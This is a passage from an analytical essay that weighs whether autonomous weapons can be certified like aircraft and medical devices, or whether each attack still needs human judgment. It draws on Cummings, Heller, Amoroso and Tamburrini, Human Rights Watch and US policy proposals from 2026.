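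Cummings does not favour certifying every kind of AI. Her paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* argues that generative AI should be kept out of weapon control until researchers can predict when it will produce false output. Many of the test results she cites are for GPT-4, which is long out of date, but her demand does not depend on them, because whoever approves a weapon needs to know in which situations it will fail as well as how often.

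### Heller's case against control during an attack

Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* adopts Cummings's proposal and argues for it more fully. Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist. He takes his definition of meaningful human control from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who want strict limits on these weapons. The definition requires a person to fully understand the situation in the target area, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

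Heller argues that people in combat rarely meet these conditions. He cites a study in which naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six realistic 18-minute scenarios. The officers gave too much weight to evidence for their own conclusions and ignored how common each kind of threat was. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

Supervising a machine creates further problems. People tend to trust a reliable machine too much, and warning them does not cure this. They can also trust it too little, as in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes disregarded data from their own system showing that an Iranian airliner was climbing, and shot it down. Operators also find it hard to stay alert for hours and then suddenly make a difficult judgment. Heller expects faster weapons and swarms of drones to make these problems worse.

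He accepts that the people who program and activate weapons have biases too. But they decide before the battle, when they can take their time, consult others and consider alternatives, so he expects them to make fewer mistakes.

Heller also relaxes Cummings's proposal by requiring a weapon to perform only "at least as well as human soldiers", not significantly better, and by letting the official in the first layer approve a general class of targets. For example, an official might approve all radar trucks in an area and a drone would then search for them. The official would not have looked at any particular truck, so avoiding a mistaken strike would depend almost entirely on how well engineers had tested the drone.

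He is right about calm decisions, but calm people can still lack information. Boeing's engineers were free of combat pressure when they wrongly assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. The person who approves a drone months before a strike may reason better than the operator who watches it during the strike, but only the operator can see that a family has stopped beside the target truck.

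### The case for judging each attack

In their 2019 report for ICRAC, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three purposes. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, should be answerable if an attack breaks the law, and should make the moral decision to take a life. They set a default level of control and would let governments agree on exceptions for some weapons.

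| Level | Division of work | Where they would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets planned in advance, or places such as the high seas where a person confirms there are no civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Purely defensive systems, such as Phalanx |
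| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Not acceptable |

They reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control when they plan an operation. They argue that planning may be enough for a known building but not for targets that appear later. Conditions can change while a weapon circles in search of a target. The state still has a duty to protect civilians during that time, but it can no longer influence what happens.

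They do not think limits on time and area solve this problem unless the limits are very tight. Their example is Brimstone, a British missile. An officer who fires several missiles at one particular line of tanks has still chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. If he instead gives Brimstone a box on the map to search for targets, the missile chooses them. An early version that worked only autonomously did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

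The law of war requires an attacker to verify targets, give warning when possible and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that machines cannot replicate the judgment this takes, and that governments wrote the law for people to apply. It also warns of an accountability gap, because it would be difficult and perhaps unjust to punish a commander for something a machine did beyond the commander's control. Its proposed treaty would ban weapons that select people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound, on the ground that this violates human dignity.

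Heller answers the moral objection by arguing that machines do not decide anything, and that when an autonomous weapon kills, the people who determined what it would attack made the decision. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines the weapon as a kind of soldier. It is less convincing for a weapon trained on pictures, because its makers may not know exactly which objects it will attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the best answer to Heller. They point out that machines make bizarre mistakes a person would easily notice, so a weapon could be better than soldiers on average and still do worse in a particular case. A person and a machine together might do better than either alone.

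But that works only if the person has time and some independent information, which is the best reply from Cummings's side. A soldier who sees only the symbol the machine puts on a screen will probably repeat the machine's mistake. The case for human control is therefore strong when the operator has a live picture and two minutes to decide, but weak when a missile will arrive in ten seconds.

Control over today's weapons already depends on both kinds of judgment, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). The Washington research institute found that it requires realistic testing and proper training, but also operators with enough information to know that a particular action is lawful.

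### What pilots, dispatchers and doctors still decide

Civil certification also leaves many decisions to people at the time of use. The FAA approves an airliner's design, but under US rules for scheduled airlines, a pilot and a dispatcher share responsibility for planning each flight and deciding whether it should go. They consider the weather, the fuel and any faulty equipment. If either thinks the flight cannot continue safely as planned, the dispatcher must cancel it or change the plan.

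In the air, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain this in writing if the FAA asks. The authorities give pilots this power because their rules cannot cover every situation.

In medicine, the FDA approves an implantable defibrillator, but a doctor decides whether a particular patient should have one. The patient must agree after hearing about the risks, including painful, unnecessary shocks. Patients can also change their minds, and some who are dying ask their doctors to switch off the shocks so that the device will not hurt them in their last hours.

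Civil certification removes the need to approve each rudder movement or each shock from a defibrillator, but people must still judge each flight and each patient. The distinction matters for the proposal to certify weapons because "each use" can mean either a mission or a single strike within it. At most, the civil comparison supports letting a weapon act without further approval during a mission that a commander has judged for that place and time. It does not support sending a weapon on a mission that nobody has considered.

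The comparison with medical devices may be too generous to a weapon that searches for its own targets. A defibrillator can shock only the patient the doctor chose, but a drone sent to find radar trucks may attack a truck that nobody has seen.

### An enemy who adapts

An enemy will study a weapon for weaknesses. If a drone never attacks trucks with a red crescent on the roof, the enemy may paint red crescents on its radar trucks. If engineers then retrain the drone to ignore the symbol, it may attack ambulances. Even a Just Security essay that favours spreading judgment across the lifecycle concedes that no testing can predict every outcome against an adaptable opponent.

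The 3/n rule is valid only if future cases resemble the test cases, and an adaptable enemy tries to make sure that they do not. A weapon that made no mistakes in 30,000 tests could therefore start to fail within a week of its first use.

Still, this difference only means that certification requires more evidence. Testers can hire people to try to fool the weapon, and an approval can expire after a few months or as soon as the enemy changes tactics. Medical device makers already have to plan for hackers, who also adapt. Shorter approvals cost more, but they make sense for a weapon whose surroundings change quickly.

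### People who gain nothing from the weapon

Passengers choose to fly, and patients accept the risks of an implant because it may save their lives. Civilians near a target have not agreed to the risk, and the attacking side usually gets the benefit. An armed force therefore cannot reason like the FDA, which weighs a patient's risk against the same patient's benefit.

This difference weakens the comparison with aviation less than the comparison with medicine. Aircraft can crash onto people on the ground, and regulators protect them by limiting that risk, without asking for their consent. A weapon's certificate could likewise set a maximum rate of mistaken attacks, regardless of how useful the weapon was.

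But somebody has to set that limit, and an armed force has an interest in a loose one. The lack of consent is therefore a strong reason for independent review. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

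Certification cannot answer the objection that letting a machine select a person to kill violates human dignity, because that objection applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. People who hold this view will reject certification for weapons aimed at people, but they could accept it for weapons that shoot down missiles.

### No agreed measure of a correct attack

Engineers can measure how hard an airliner touches down, and IDx could compare its software's answers with those of expert readers. Weapons testers can measure some things just as well. If they park 50 radar trucks and 5,000 ordinary ones on a range, they know which trucks the drone should attack.

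Testers cannot measure lawfulness in this way because some cases have no agreed answer against which to score a machine's. In 1991 the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. American officials said it made biological weapons, and Cummings notes that people still debate whether it was a legitimate target.

Even where the right answer is known, "better than humans" depends on which humans the testers choose. The figures in this table are invented.

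| | Ordinary trucks attacked, per 1,000 | Radar trucks missed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew with ten seconds and one camera | 20 | 10 |
| Crew with two minutes and a second camera | 2 | 12 |
| Autonomous drone | 8 | 5 |

The drone is better than the hurried crew on both counts, but it attacks four times as many ordinary trucks as the crew with more time. A maker would prefer the comparison with the hurried crew. Cummings's phrase "similar circumstances" does not establish which comparison to use, because an armed force can often change the circumstances by giving its crews more time or better equipment. A fair test would compare the drone with the best human arrangement the force could use.

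The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious problem for judging whether an attack is lawful than for recognising objects. For object recognition, it only raises the evidence required, because governments could agree on test sets and a human baseline.

### Legal tests that depend on the moment

To judge proportionality, a commander weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and both can change within an hour. Suppose an enemy radar truck is parked beside a house where three civilians live, and twelve aircraft are due to fly past at midnight. At eleven o'clock a commander might reasonably decide that destroying the truck is worth the risk to the civilians. At half past eleven headquarters cancels the flight. The drone still recognises the truck and the house perfectly, but the attack may now be unlawful because there is less military gain from destroying the truck.

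Miller (2025) explains why better software would not solve this. How much harm is proportionate depends partly on what is morally at stake in winning the battle. A computer can follow only substitutes for that judgment, such as a rule to shoot at armed figures in a certain uniform when nobody else is near. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody supervises but thinks some supervised ones may be acceptable under strict conditions.

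Supporters of certification could reply that a commander can settle the question in advance with a cautious rule, such as forbidding an attack if the drone detects anyone within 100 metres. This rule would prevent many deaths, and testers could check that the drone follows it. But the drone's camera cannot detect people inside the house, and the rule would not stop the attack if the reason for it disappeared.

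Because of this difference, the analogy fails wherever civilians may be present or the target's value may change. More tests would not help, because the facts to be judged do not yet exist when the authority signs the certificate. Certification can show that a weapon recognises trucks and stays within its limits, but a person who knows the current situation still has to weigh the attack shortly beforehand, and someone has to be able to call it off.

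That judgment might remain valid for hours on an empty stretch of sea, but for only a few minutes beside a busy road. Human Rights Watch suggests that a treaty could limit the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force. Cummings's proposal works well for weapons that shoot down missiles far from any town, because almost no weighing remains to be done.

### Proposals in 2026

Some recent American proposals combine certification with human judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require military AI to meet standards before the Pentagon awards a contract. Makers would have to disclose their systems' tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. The group also wants a minimum time for a person to decide, and would allow fully autonomous attacks only as an exception for particular missions. Deveraux (2026),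 in a monograph for the US military, treats certification as one of several pillars of a policy on how forces may use autonomous weapons.

A Senate bill that Elissa Slotkin introduced in March would write the comparison with humans into law. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the Pentagon would need evidence that an AI system's error rate does not exceed the documented human rate before using certain waivers. This is closer to Heller's standard than to Cummings's, since the system would only have to match the human error rate.

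The bill also presupposes a record of how often people make mistakes. The incident repository that a Senate committee proposed would cover system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. To compare machines with people, the Pentagon would also have to record how often its crews misidentify targets without AI, including errors noticed before firing.
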